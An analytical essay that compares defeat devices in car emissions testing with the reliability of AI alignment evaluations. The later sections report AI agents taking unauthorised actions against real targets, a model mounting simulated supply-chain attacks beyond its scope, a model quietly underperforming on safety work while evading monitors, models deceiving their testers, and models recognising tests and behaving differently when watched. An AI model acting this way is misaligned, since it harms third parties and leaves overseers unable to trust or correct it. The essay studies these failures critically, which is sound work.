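The supplemental tests of 1996 dealt with more than aggressive driving. EPA's *Final Rule for Final Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1996) also names rapid changes of speed, the minutes after starting and the use of air conditioning as things that the old cycle represented badly. The tests use two new schedules. US06 reaches 80 miles per hour and accelerates at up to 8.46 miles per hour per second, against 3.3 in the original cycle. SC03 puts the car in a room at 95 °F (35 °C) with the air conditioning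 running. For hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, a weighted sum of all three tests gives the supplemental result:

supplemental result = 0.35 × FTP + 0.28 × US06 + 0.37 × SC03

When Thompson and colleagues recorded real trips in California, US06 matched driving on a Los Angeles motorway outside the rush hour well, but no test cycle represented mountain roads. On a route up Mount Baldy and back, their cars spent 56% of the time between 50 and 90 kilometres an hour, compared with only about 20% of the original cycle and 18% of US06.

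Adding test schedules closes known gaps, but it does much less to stop a manufacturer from making a car behave differently on the test, because the new schedules are also fixed and public.

### The truck engines of 1998

In October 1998 seven makers of heavy-duty diesel engines, including Caterpillar and Cummins, settled with the US government over software in about 1.3 million engines. To certify a truck engine, laboratories run it on a bench, outside the truck, through a test of about 20 minutes with frequent stops and starts. According to the government, the software detected long stretches of steady motorway driving and changed the timing of the fuel injection. This saved fuel but raised nitrogen oxide emissions to as much as three times the limit. The companies denied wrongdoing but paid $83.4 million in civil penalties.

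US law calls hardware or software of this kind a defeat device and bans it. It isn't always obvious what counts as one, because regulations let engineers reduce emission control in some conditions, for instance to keep an engine from damaging itself, and a carmaker can describe many reductions as engine protection. The truck makers' software looks like ordinary tuning for fuel economy until someone compares how it behaves on the road with how it behaves in the test.

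The settlements led to a different kind of rule, the not-to-exceed limit, which caps a truck engine's emissions over any stretch of 30 seconds or more within a wide range of speeds and loads. Checking compliance requires instruments carried on the truck. The settling companies paid West Virginia University to develop a portable system, and road testing of trucks became routine. By 2011, a new heavy-duty diesel engine faced tests in use as well as two kinds of laboratory test (Music, *Comparison of a Work-Based Window Method to NTE Method*, 2011). EPA publishes the results from manufacturers such as Cummins in its *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines*.

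Cars had no equivalent. Regulators did call in cars that owners had driven for at least 50,000 miles, but they tested them on rollers, with the same published schedules as for new cars. These checks could detect a worn-out catalyst, but not a car programmed to recognize the schedule.

### Volkswagen's software

The Justice Department's January 2017 press release, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, describes how the company built such a car.

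1. In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began to design a diesel engine for the stricter American limits. They came to the conclusion that they could not both meet the nitrogen oxide limit and make a car that enough Americans would buy.
2. They wrote software that compared the way the car was moving with the standard driving cycles, which regulators publish.
3. If the movement matched a cycle, the software ran the emission controls in a "dyno mode" that met the limit. In all other driving it used a "street mode" that cut the controls back, and nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the limit.
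4. Around 2012 parts of the exhaust system began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in dyno mode, which put more stress on the hardware.
5. In 2014 they reversed the starting point, so that the car began each trip in street mode and changed over only when it detected a test. To make the detection more reliable they added the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver on rollers has little reason to turn. They sent the change to existing cars as a software update and told regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions.

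About 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 carried the software in the United States.

The test's fixed conditions allowed two laboratories to get the same result, but they also allowed the software to detect the test. Varying the conditions at random would have made the test harder to detect, but also harder to repeat.

### Three cars on the roads of California

A small study found the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, had seen high on-road emissions from European diesels and wanted to know how the versions built for stricter American limits compared. It hired the West Virginia laboratory that had worked on trucks, for about $69,000 according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

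The engineers chose three diesel cars certified to the 0.07 limit. They rented two from agencies and got the third from a private owner. None showed a fault code. Their report calls them Vehicles A, B and C, and WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two that did badly as Volkswagens. Vehicle A stored its nitrogen oxides in a trap that the engine had to clean out regularly. Vehicles B and C injected urea into the exhaust to break down the nitrogen oxides.

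A laboratory's constant volume sampler is too big for the boot of a car, so road tests use a portable analyser that works out the mass of each gas differently. A meter on the tailpipe measures the flow of exhaust directly, while instruments measure the concentration of each gas. Multiplying flow by concentration and adding up the results over the trip gives the grams emitted, and satellite positioning gives the distance. With the instruments, gas bottles and two people aboard, Vehicle A weighed 9% more than it would have on the rollers.

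Thompson and colleagues drove all three cars over five fixed routes: a motorway, the mountain road, and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The Los Angeles street route was essentially LA4, the source of the official cycle. They also drove Vehicle B from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 kilometres.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the five road routes | Official cycle, in the laboratory |
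|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.035 grams per mile, half the limit |
| Vehicle B | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.026 grams per mile, under half the limit |
| Vehicle C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not in this comparison |

On the road, Vehicle A emitted between 1 and 2.5 grams per mile, about as much as the law allowed in the late 1970s.

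The test design addressed most of the possible explanations for the gap between laboratory and road emissions. The engineers checked the portable analyser by running it alongside the laboratory's equipment on the official cycle. Vehicles A and B burned diesel from the same batch in both settings, so a difference in fuel can't explain their results. Cold starts raise emissions, but the laboratory test began with a cold engine and the road tests with a warm one, which should have made the road results lower. Extra weight can't account for a factor of fifteen. Carbon monoxide from the same cars on the same trips was well under its limit, so the cars weren't running badly in general.

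Road results vary more than laboratory ones. The motorway route took 54 minutes in light traffic and an hour and 41 minutes in the evening rush. Vehicle C drove the downtown Los Angeles route on a public holiday and averaged 38 kilometres an hour, while the other two averaged 24, which makes the cars harder to compare. With this much variation, a manufacturer could have blamed traffic if Vehicle A had been only 20% over the limit.

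The study did not prove that anyone had cheated, and its report accuses no one and warns against drawing general conclusions from three cars. Some of the evidence suggested an innocent cause. Vehicle B averaged six times the limit on the Seattle trip but fell below it on flat stretches with the cruise control on, as one might expect of a system that works less well under changing load. Vehicle C, which was not made by Volkswagen, had trouble on the mountain.

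California's regulators and EPA then spent more than 18 months asking Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions and testing cars themselves. According to the Justice Department, employees answered with data meant to suggest mechanical problems. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that the agency issued its formal notice on 18 September 2015. By then the company had admitted to the software, which first appeared in cars from model year 2009. Volkswagen later paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion.

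### The gap in Europe

European diesels exceeded their test results on a larger scale, and often without software that detected the test. Thompson and colleagues cite work by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which found that diesel cars on the road emitted on average four to seven times the nitrogen oxides that their certification allowed. The cars spanned three successive generations of limits, Euro 3 to Euro 5. The researchers concluded that tighter certification limits had not produced cuts of the same size on the road.

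Part of the reason was that the test was very gentle. Relative positive acceleration, which measures how much a driver speeds up over a given distance, is one way to describe how demanding a drive is. The European cycle of the time had a value of 0.15 metres per second squared, compared with 0.23 for the American FTP and 0.52 for US06. Thompson and colleagues' five Californian routes averaged between 0.24 and 0.33. A car tuned for the European cycle therefore had to meet the limits only in driving about half as demanding as ordinary traffic.

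Some manufacturers also used the allowance for engine protection. Volkswagen diesels considered by the EU's Court of Justice in 2022 reduced their exhaust treatment when the outside temperature was below 15 °C or above 33 °C. Laboratory tests were not run below 15 °C, but much of Europe is colder than that for much of the year. The court ruled that such software was a defeat device, and that a manufacturer could justify it only by an immediate risk of damage or accident.

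ICCT (2014) then gathered road measurements from 15 recent diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres. Nearly all of the European data came from members of a working group that was preparing a road test for EU law, so the better method existed before the scandal made it politically easier to adopt.

### Repairs to the test

American regulators kept the laboratory procedure and made the checks around it less predictable. In September 2015 EPA told manufacturers that it would add evaluations to its own testing to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Volkswagen's settlement required it to test its cars on the road with portable analysers of the type used to catch it, and EPA has posted the reports for 2017 and 2018. West Virginia engineers also tested five Jeep and Ram diesels both in the laboratory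 and on the road (Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*).

The EU went further and added a road test to certification. Its working group had considered two solutions. In the first, laboratories would generate a random driving cycle for each test, which would keep conditions controlled while leaving no fixed schedule for software to recognise. In the second, drivers would take the car onto public roads with a portable analyser. The EU chose the second, which became a legal requirement for new types of car in September 2017. Each trip lasts 90 to 120 minutes and is split roughly equally between town, country and motorway driving.

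Because portable instruments are less exact, and because many diesels could not yet comply, lawmakers allowed the road result to exceed the laboratory limit by a conformity factor:

permitted road emissions = conformity factor × laboratory limit

The laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides from a diesel car was 0.08 grams per kilometre. The limit on the road was this figure multiplied by a factor, which was 2.1 at first and so allowed 0.168 grams. For new types of car, the factor fell to 1.43 in 2020 and to 1.1 in 2023, which lowered the road limit to 0.088 grams. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued over the early factors, arguing that the EU had in effect raised the limit and had no power to do so this way. They won in 2018 but lost on appeal in 2022, when the Court of Justice held that they had no standing.

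The cities' objection to the factor of 2.1 was reasonable, since it was far more than instrument error could justify. Still, a published factor of 2.1 was better than an unpublished one of four to seven, and regulators could tighten it on a timetable. They treated the gap between test and road emissions as a quantity to measure and reduce.

A road test can still miss some emissions, because the rules restrict it to certain temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, and a car may emit more outside those conditions. But software designed to recognise the test would have to distinguish a car carrying an analyser from one carrying luggage on the same road, which is much harder than detecting that a car is on laboratory rollers.

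### Euro 7 and the brakes

Euro 7, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies to new types of cars and vans from 29 November 2026 and to every new car and van from 29 November 2027. Trucks and buses follow in 2028 and 2029. For cars, it leaves the exhaust limits for gases at the Euro 6 level. It lowers the size of the smallest particles counted from 23 nanometres to 10, requires cars to stay within the limits for longer, and sets the minimum capacity an electric car's battery must keep.

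It also limits the fine dust that brakes shed, to 3 milligrams per kilometre for battery-electric cars and 7 for most other cars. Limits on tyre wear will follow. To measure brake dust, engineers had to repeat much of what their predecessors did for exhaust. They enclosed a brake in a chamber with a controlled flow of air, caught the particles on a filter and agreed on a driving cycle, which lasts almost four and a half hours and includes 303 stops. The law had not limited brake dust before, but regulators could state the limit in milligrams, without having to define a new unit.

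Euro 7 cars must also monitor their own emissions while in use. This gives regulators far more data than road tests with an analyser, but the data is weaker evidence against a dishonest manufacturer because the manufacturer supplies the sensors and software that produce it.

### The same grams by another route

On the laboratory rollers, Volkswagen's cars emitted half the permitted nitrogen oxides or less, and the analysers recorded this correctly. The mistake was to infer the cars' emissions on the road from that result. The engineers who tested the cars on the road could check this inference because nitrogen oxides are the same substance in both places. They put a different instrument on the same tailpipe, measured in the same unit and compared the result with the same limit. They didn't need to see the software's code or know how it worked.

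Grams per mile remained the metric even though the official test had failed for years. Nobody proposed a new unit after 2015. Regulators instead changed where and how they measured emissions, and the old limits were still meaningful.

The engineers could run the check without Volkswagen's permission or even its knowledge, because anyone can rent a car and the instruments were on the market. The check worked partly because the excess was too large for traffic, hills and a 9% heavier car to obscure. If a manufacturer had cheated by 30%, it might well have gone undetected.

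AI models can also recognise tests. An evaluator who suspects that a model behaves better when tested needs an equivalent of the second instrument, a way to measure the same property in ordinary use without relying on the original test or the developer's word.

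## What alignment tests measure and how far the scores can be trusted

The claim that "nobody can measure alignment" may mean that researchers disagree on what alignment is, or that no test measures it reliably even under an agreed definition. A legislature can settle the definition for legal purposes by choosing one, much as Congress chose which pollutants to limit in 1970, but it can't make a test reliable by requiring its use.

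*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses a framework that separates the two problems. It has four levels, which in a school might be: a loose background idea ("good at maths"), a definition precise enough to work with ("able to solve the problems on the syllabus"), the instrument (an exam paper with its marking scheme), and the score (64%). Teachers can mark the papers correctly while disagreeing about the syllabus, and even if they agree on it, they can set a paper that mostly tests reading speed. That paper would lack construct validity, meaning its score would not reflect the property it is supposed to measure.

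Researchers disagree about what alignment means. Casper and Mindermann define it as an activity of developers, while *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines it as the extent to which an AI system's goals agree with a set of human values or preferences. A model that helps a burglar plan a break-in as he asked could do well under a definition based on its user's intentions and badly under one based on most people's values.

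Much of this argument goes away for narrower properties. Whether a model stays within the task its user authorised is a fairly clear question, so alignment tests should be most likely to work there. In 2026, a government institute and a developer both tested the same two models for this property.

### A tendency and a mass of gas

Most alignment tests measure a propensity by counting how often a model does something unwanted in a set of situations. The result is a percentage, which looks at least as precise as an emissions figure in grams per mile.

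Emissions tests measure pollutants in grams, a unit that is the same for every car and existed before exhaust testing. Alignment tests measure a propensity in failures per attempt, and the people who write each test decide what counts as a failure and as an attempt. An attempt may be one question or a whole day's work. If two teams choose different definitions, their percentages are in effect in different units.

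Grams can also be added up, across the cold and warm parts of a trip or across every car in a city. To combine failure rates, someone must first decide how much each situation counts. Suppose model A oversteps its instructions in 10% of office tasks and 40% of security tasks, while model B does so in 20% and 10%. If 90% of tasks are office work, A's overall rate is 13% and B's is 19%, so A looks safer. If the tasks divide equally, A's rate is 25% and B's is 15%, so B looks safer.

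Emissions testers share some of this problem, since the 43% weight for cold starts is also a choice. But speed, acceleration and engine temperature describe most of what matters about a drive, and a recorder in the car can log them. Nobody has such a short list for the situations an AI model may meet. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) varied four features of a scenario: the research motivation, the type of activity, the threat that another model would replace the one under test, and the model's autonomy. Three settings for each would make 81 combinations, and the paper lists scenario coverage among its limitations.

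Alignment test scores are also less closely tied to harm than emissions measurements are. A gram of carbon monoxide has the same effect on the air whichever tailpipe it came from, but a simple count of alignment failures gives a rude email the same weight as a deleted hospital database.

### The AI Security Institute's simulations

Earlier in 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a security incident of its own while running a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had given the agents internet access to download tools. According to OpenAI,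 nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use that access, and AISI considers this a possible contributing cause.

AISI then built a test for the same behaviour and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model in September. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) summarises the results, and *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

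1. An AI model wrote 100 scenarios. In each one, the model under test has to solve a hard cybersecurity challenge against a named target. The instructions list the parts of the network that are in scope. The public internet isn't on the list, but it appears to be reachable.
2. Most scenarios begin partway through the job, with a summary of earlier attempts that have all failed. The summary suggests next steps, none of which involves attacking anyone outside the exercise.
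3. A second AI model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulates everything that the tested model interacts with, including websites and people. The tested model cannot reach any real system.
4. Each scenario runs five times, for up to 200 turns.
5. AI judges grade the records. Researchers refined the judges' instructions and checked their verdicts against human review.

AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity, to see what the model would attempt without them. The results therefore describe the model's own tendencies, not the risk from the product OpenAI sells.

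AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with outside software that the real target relies on, and it recorded how far each run went. Looking into an outside project or preparing code privately affected nobody else. A run had effects outside the permitted scope once the model began to deceive outsiders. The headline figure counts only runs that reached the most serious stage, in which the model tried to get malicious code into somebody else's project. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports rates of 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios.

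These rates depend on the length of the test. Some runs used up their budget while the model was stuck at an earlier stage, and Souly and colleagues say a longer test might have given higher rates. The 29.2% is a rate per run of at most 200 turns, just as an emissions figure is a rate per mile.

The models' ranking also depends on which behaviour a grader counts. AISI counted attacks and ranked Astra the worst of the three models, but a grader who counted failures to ask permission would have ranked it the best. On the ten scenarios that had most often produced violations in early testing, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs, while the two older models never asked. The test always replied with the same automated message, which told Astra to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this message as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that it was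 probably automated.

### One added sentence

AISI also ran the ten scenarios with one more line in the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%).

One sentence changed AISI's result by a factor of more than six, although the model was the same. For comparison, the switch from the 1972 to the 1975 emissions procedure lowered the hydrocarbon figure for the car in the earlier example by a factor of 1.6.

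The drop suggests that the original version measured both how broadly a model reads a vague permission and how willing it is to break a clear rule. The added line removes most of the vagueness, so the remaining 8% mainly measures rule-breaking. Not all of the other attacks were honest misunderstandings, because even under the original wording, Astra sometimes attacked after classing the target as out of scope in its written reasoning. In different runs, it described the attack as harmless by design, pointed to the lack of an explicit ban, or treated the attack as the last option available.

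A regulator who wanted to set a limit on this behaviour would have to choose one wording for the instructions. Clear instructions make the results easier to interpret, but vague ones may be closer to ordinary use, given that AISI's own staff had left the internet out of theirs. Researchers could survey how operators word their instructions, much as EPA studied how people drove by putting recorders in cars in Baltimore, and weight the test to match.

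Because of this sensitivity, a company could also improve its score by adding AISI's sentence to the standing instructions of every agent it sells. The sentence might cut violations in ordinary use as much as it did in the simulation, which would make it an excellent and nearly free safety measure. But it might work only in scenarios like AISI's, in which case little besides the score would improve. The test could not show which had happened, because the result would look the same either way.

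### Two tests that disagree

After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built its own test of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
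|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scope test | 48% | 0% |
| AISI's simulations | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra is a great improvement over its predecessor, Sol, on OpenAI's test but several times worse on AISI's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, calls Astra better aligned than Sol. It also reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

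Both organisations' results may be correct. They used different scenarios and defined failure differently. OpenAI counted any step beyond the authorised target, while AISI's figure covers only complete attacks. The stricter definition can't explain the reversal by itself, because it should lower both models' rates, and Astra's is higher on AISI's test. Training might explain it, because a developer that has just had an incident will train its next model against that kind of behaviour, and the training may not carry over to situations that look different. AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it.

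If two laboratories ranked two cars in opposite orders, engineers could connect both sets of instruments to the same tailpipe and look for the cause of the disagreement. The nearest equivalent for alignment tests is to swap parts of the tests, so that one team's grader judges the other team's runs.

### The same answers under five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell made such an exchange with five established benchmarks that test whether a chatbot will answer harmful requests. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, an AI judge instructed to decide whether an answer is unsafe. All five take their categories of harm from major AI companies' usage policies, so one might expect them to agree.

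Thirteen openly available models answered every prompt once, and five scorers judged the answers, giving 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Because all five judged the same answers, any difference between them on one prompt set came from the scoring. The scorers disagreed greatly on the answers to prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark.

| Scorer | Share of answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|
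| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | 45% |
| HarmEval | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer counts only answers with specific harmful details. Both definitions are defensible, so a law that limited unsafe answers to 20% would mean almost nothing unless it named the scorer, because the same model could pass under one and fail under the other.

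Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts, and the scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small. The gap between 12% and 97% on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts is much harder to attribute to a small sample.

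A regulator might not mind scorers giving different scores if they all ranked the models in the same order, since it could then adjust the limit to suit the scorer. The scorers nearly agreed on the order at the extremes. One version of Google's Gemma was always among the three safest models, and two models whose refusals had been deliberately removed were always among the four least safe. The order was much less stable in the middle, where one model adapted for finance moved across nine places. A pass mark would probably fall in that middle group, since companies with clearly safe models have little to fear from it.

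Some kinds of harm were easier to measure than others. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used a method from psychology that compares two correlations. If benchmarks measure fraud, their rankings of models on fraud should agree more closely than the rankings on different harms within one benchmark. Fraud passed, with a correlation of 0.84 between benchmarks against 0.81 between harms. Privacy failed badly, at 0.29 against 0.69, so a model's privacy ranking depended more on the choice of benchmark than on anything to do with privacy. Four of the ten categories passed, all by small margins.

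The experiment tested only how models answer harmful requests, which is a small part of alignment, and the models were much smaller than frontier ones. But scoring is unlikely to be easier for agents, whose records can run to hundreds of steps. When the independent evaluator METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, such as extracting the expected answer from hidden files. METR also thinks the cheating rate it observes can reflect more than a model's own propensities.

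The strict JailbreakBench scorer gave the most consistent readings from one set of prompts to another, with an average standard deviation of 0.056. Test designers can make scores more repeatable by setting narrow, explicit rules for what counts as a failure, although those rules may leave out some of what people care about.

### What 210 benchmarks leave out

Five benchmarks might be an unrepresentative sample. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 and found that 79 of them, or 38%, explicitly grounded their definitions or proxies in an established framework, an outside regulation or a social standard. The rest relied on their developers' own ideas of what to count, which may be sensible but which other teams have no particular reason to share.

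Yu and colleagues compare this with temperature, where scales rest on physical reference points such as the freezing point of water. A toxicity score has no such reference point. If a developer cuts the score from 0.48 to 0.23, the harm to users does not necessarily fall by half, because nobody has checked how the two are related.

About 79% of the benchmarks report mainly or only a pass rate. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels by something firmer than the authors' judgement or a model's. A pass rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

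calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a large collection of real chatbot conversations to estimate the shares.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
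| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The last column is calculated from the formula. Yu and colleagues report about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but their inputs don't produce these values, and they may have mixed up the two rows. Either way, refusal rates that look fairly similar correspond to frequencies that differ by a factor of several hundred.

The correction supplies a proper denominator, which most alignment scores lack. It works because people can count requests to a chatbot and sort them into categories. It doesn't measure how bad each unrefused request is, so adding up the last column would give a total dominated by sexual content and almost unaffected by self-harm.

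The review also found that 81% of the benchmarks cover only risks defined in advance, so they can't detect a failure that nobody thought of. Two months after Astra's release, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model had been underperforming on safety research without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it.

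### Asking a model what it would do

The cheapest alignment test is a questionnaire. A tester describes a situation and asks the model what it would do, or which option is right. In one item from TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, the model plays a babysitter and must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers to questions about described situations are poor evidence of how an AI agent will act. They compare the tests with personality questionnaires, which psychologists trust only if people who score as extraverted also behave that way. To infer an agent's behaviour from a model's answers, one has to assume that the answers still hold when the model has tools and memory, and when the situations are real rather than described.

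They concentrate on tools and memory, and find four ways in which the agent's position differs from the questionnaire's.

- The inputs are different. A questionnaire states the moral problem in a few lines, while an agent may have to notice it among lunch plans, product announcements and a fire safety policy.
- The outputs are different too. The model picks from a short list of options, but an agent builds a course of action out of many small steps, each of which can look harmless.
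- An agent gets feedback from its surroundings and adapts, whereas a questionnaire normally ends after one answer.
- The software around an agent prompts it to plan and lets it store information, which changes how the model reasons.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that these differences matter in practice. In some studies, models usually refused a harmful request in a chat but often carried it out when working as agents. In another, researchers gave a misaligned model standard safety training, after which it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. The second finding is stronger evidence because the researchers compared the same model after the same training, and whether the training seemed to have worked depended on the kind of test.

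Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their evidence as preliminary and the question as open. A more direct experiment would give one model the same dilemmas twice, as questions and as live tasks, and compare its answers with its actions. Their criticism applies fully to benchmarks that use single questions, but mostly not to AISI's simulations, because AISI recorded what an agent did over many turns. In Yu and colleagues' review, 68% of benchmarks rely on isolated one-turn exchanges.

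Counting refusals has a similar weakness, because agents that refuse equally often can behave differently. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, gave authorised security tasks to a standard version of a Gemma model and to a version with fewer restrictions. Neither version refused anything or took an unsafe action, but the standard version completed 0.7% of the tasks and the less restricted version completed 14.0%.

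### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Despite these weaknesses, OpenAI requires models of Astra's class to pass a set of alignment tests before it makes them broadly available to its own staff, according to its system card. The company's concern is partly about security. For a model with Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI wants safeguards against unauthorised action by the model as well as against criminals who use it.

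Alignment tests also led OpenAI to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in the tests. It had more trouble than it should in keeping to authorised tasks, and it was more deceptive about its work.

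The limit worked in one respect, because OpenAI measured its model, found that it missed a standard, and gave up a launch. Giving up a launch is expensive, which suggests that OpenAI took the result seriously. But it published neither the model's scores nor the standard, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 missed narrowly or by a wide margin, or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same tests. Like the meat plant, OpenAI sets its own limits, but no inspector checks whether OpenAI keeps to them.

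The decision also rested on an observed failure, which is the kind of result that alignment tests are best at producing. A model that deceives its testers in a fair scenario is capable of deception and sometimes engages in it, whatever the exact rate. A clean result is weaker evidence, because the model may fail in a scenario that nobody wrote. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. So a company can reasonably withhold a model because of a bad score, but a good score does not entitle it to call another model safe. An emissions certificate permits the sale of a car, so it also has to support approval based on a good result.

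### Were early emissions tests any better?

Defenders of alignment testing can point out that emissions tests were also crude at first. California's original limits applied to the concentration of pollutants in exhaust, regardless of its volume, and the federal driving cycle left out hard acceleration. Regulators still used these tests to set limits, and cars became cleaner. On this view, alignment tests are at the stage emissions tests had reached in about 1960.

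The history of car emissions regulation partly supports this. A crude test can justify a first rule, especially one that only has to catch very bad cases. If regulators had waited for a perfect driving cycle, they still would not have set any emissions limits.

Engineers could find the errors in early emissions tests because they could measure the same pollutants better. To check whether measuring concentration made large engines look cleaner than they were, they could collect all the exhaust and calculate the mass of each pollutant. Alignment researchers can show that scorers disagree, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did, but they have no complete measurement of alignment that would let them check which scorer is right.

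Thermometers are a better precedent for the optimists. People built useful ones long before they had a good theory of heat. They had no true temperature to check them against, so they used fixed points, such as the freezing point of water, and compared different instruments with each other. Perhaps alignment researchers can manage without a perfect definition if their tests start to agree.

How far an alignment score can be trusted currently depends on the property being tested. Different benchmarks give quite similar results on which chatbots will help with fraud, which is some reason to think those scores reflect the models themselves. Their results on privacy don't agree. On whether an agent stays within its scope, the two tests of GPT-6 Astra gave opposite results, even though the definition seemed clear.

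Alignment tests also go out of date quickly. Engineers had almost twenty years to refine the emissions test, and throughout that time cars still burned petrol and sent exhaust through a tailpipe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer dates from 2023 and already labels nearly everything unsafe. OpenAI has retired two of its tests for resistance to malicious instructions because recent models score almost full marks. When OpenAI changes a test, it can run older models on the new version, roughly as EPA did when it restated the 1974 limits. This keeps scores comparable for a model or two. The nitrogen oxide limits from 1975 to 2009 can be compared because they all rest on one basic procedure, but OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores directly between one system card and the next.

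## Models that behave differently when tested

AISI's main caveat about the attacks in its simulations was that GPT-6 Astra may have recognised the scenarios as artificial. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, its score can accurately measure its behaviour in the test but poorly predict its behaviour in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesels similarly passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions while it ran.

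According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was looking up information in a text as early as 2024 when it remarked that it might be in a test. A later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, could often work out exactly what an alignment test was for.

### How training can produce the difference

A model can come to behave differently when tested, even if nobody planned it. This happens in five steps, and researchers have directly observed the first two.

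1. Tests contain cues. Souly separates cues in the task from cues in the environment. A chance to sabotage safety research is an unusual task, whoever sets it. An environment can look artificial because its tools are suspiciously convenient or its replies seem fake.
2. The model picks up the difference. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal that separates test prompts from real ones. In the two models whose training they could follow, it existed before the developers had trained them as assistants, and that training strengthened it.
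3. Alignment training rewards good behaviour in scenarios that carry such cues.
4. Training on ordinary tasks mostly rewards finishing them. A monitor penalises the rule violations it catches, but it misses some.
5. The model can then earn high rewards in both kinds of training by following the rules where the cues appear and breaking them elsewhere when that pays.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives behind the last three steps. Training favours a violation when

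extra reward from the violation > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose that breaking a rule raises a model's chance of finishing a task from 40% to 90%, and that finishing earns 10 points. The violation is then worth 5 extra points on average. If the monitor catches 20% of violations and deducts 20 points each time, the expected penalty is 4 points, so training favours the violation. If the monitor caught 30%, the expected penalty would be 6 points, and training would favour following the rule. But more training can also make the model better at evading the monitor, and therefore less safe.

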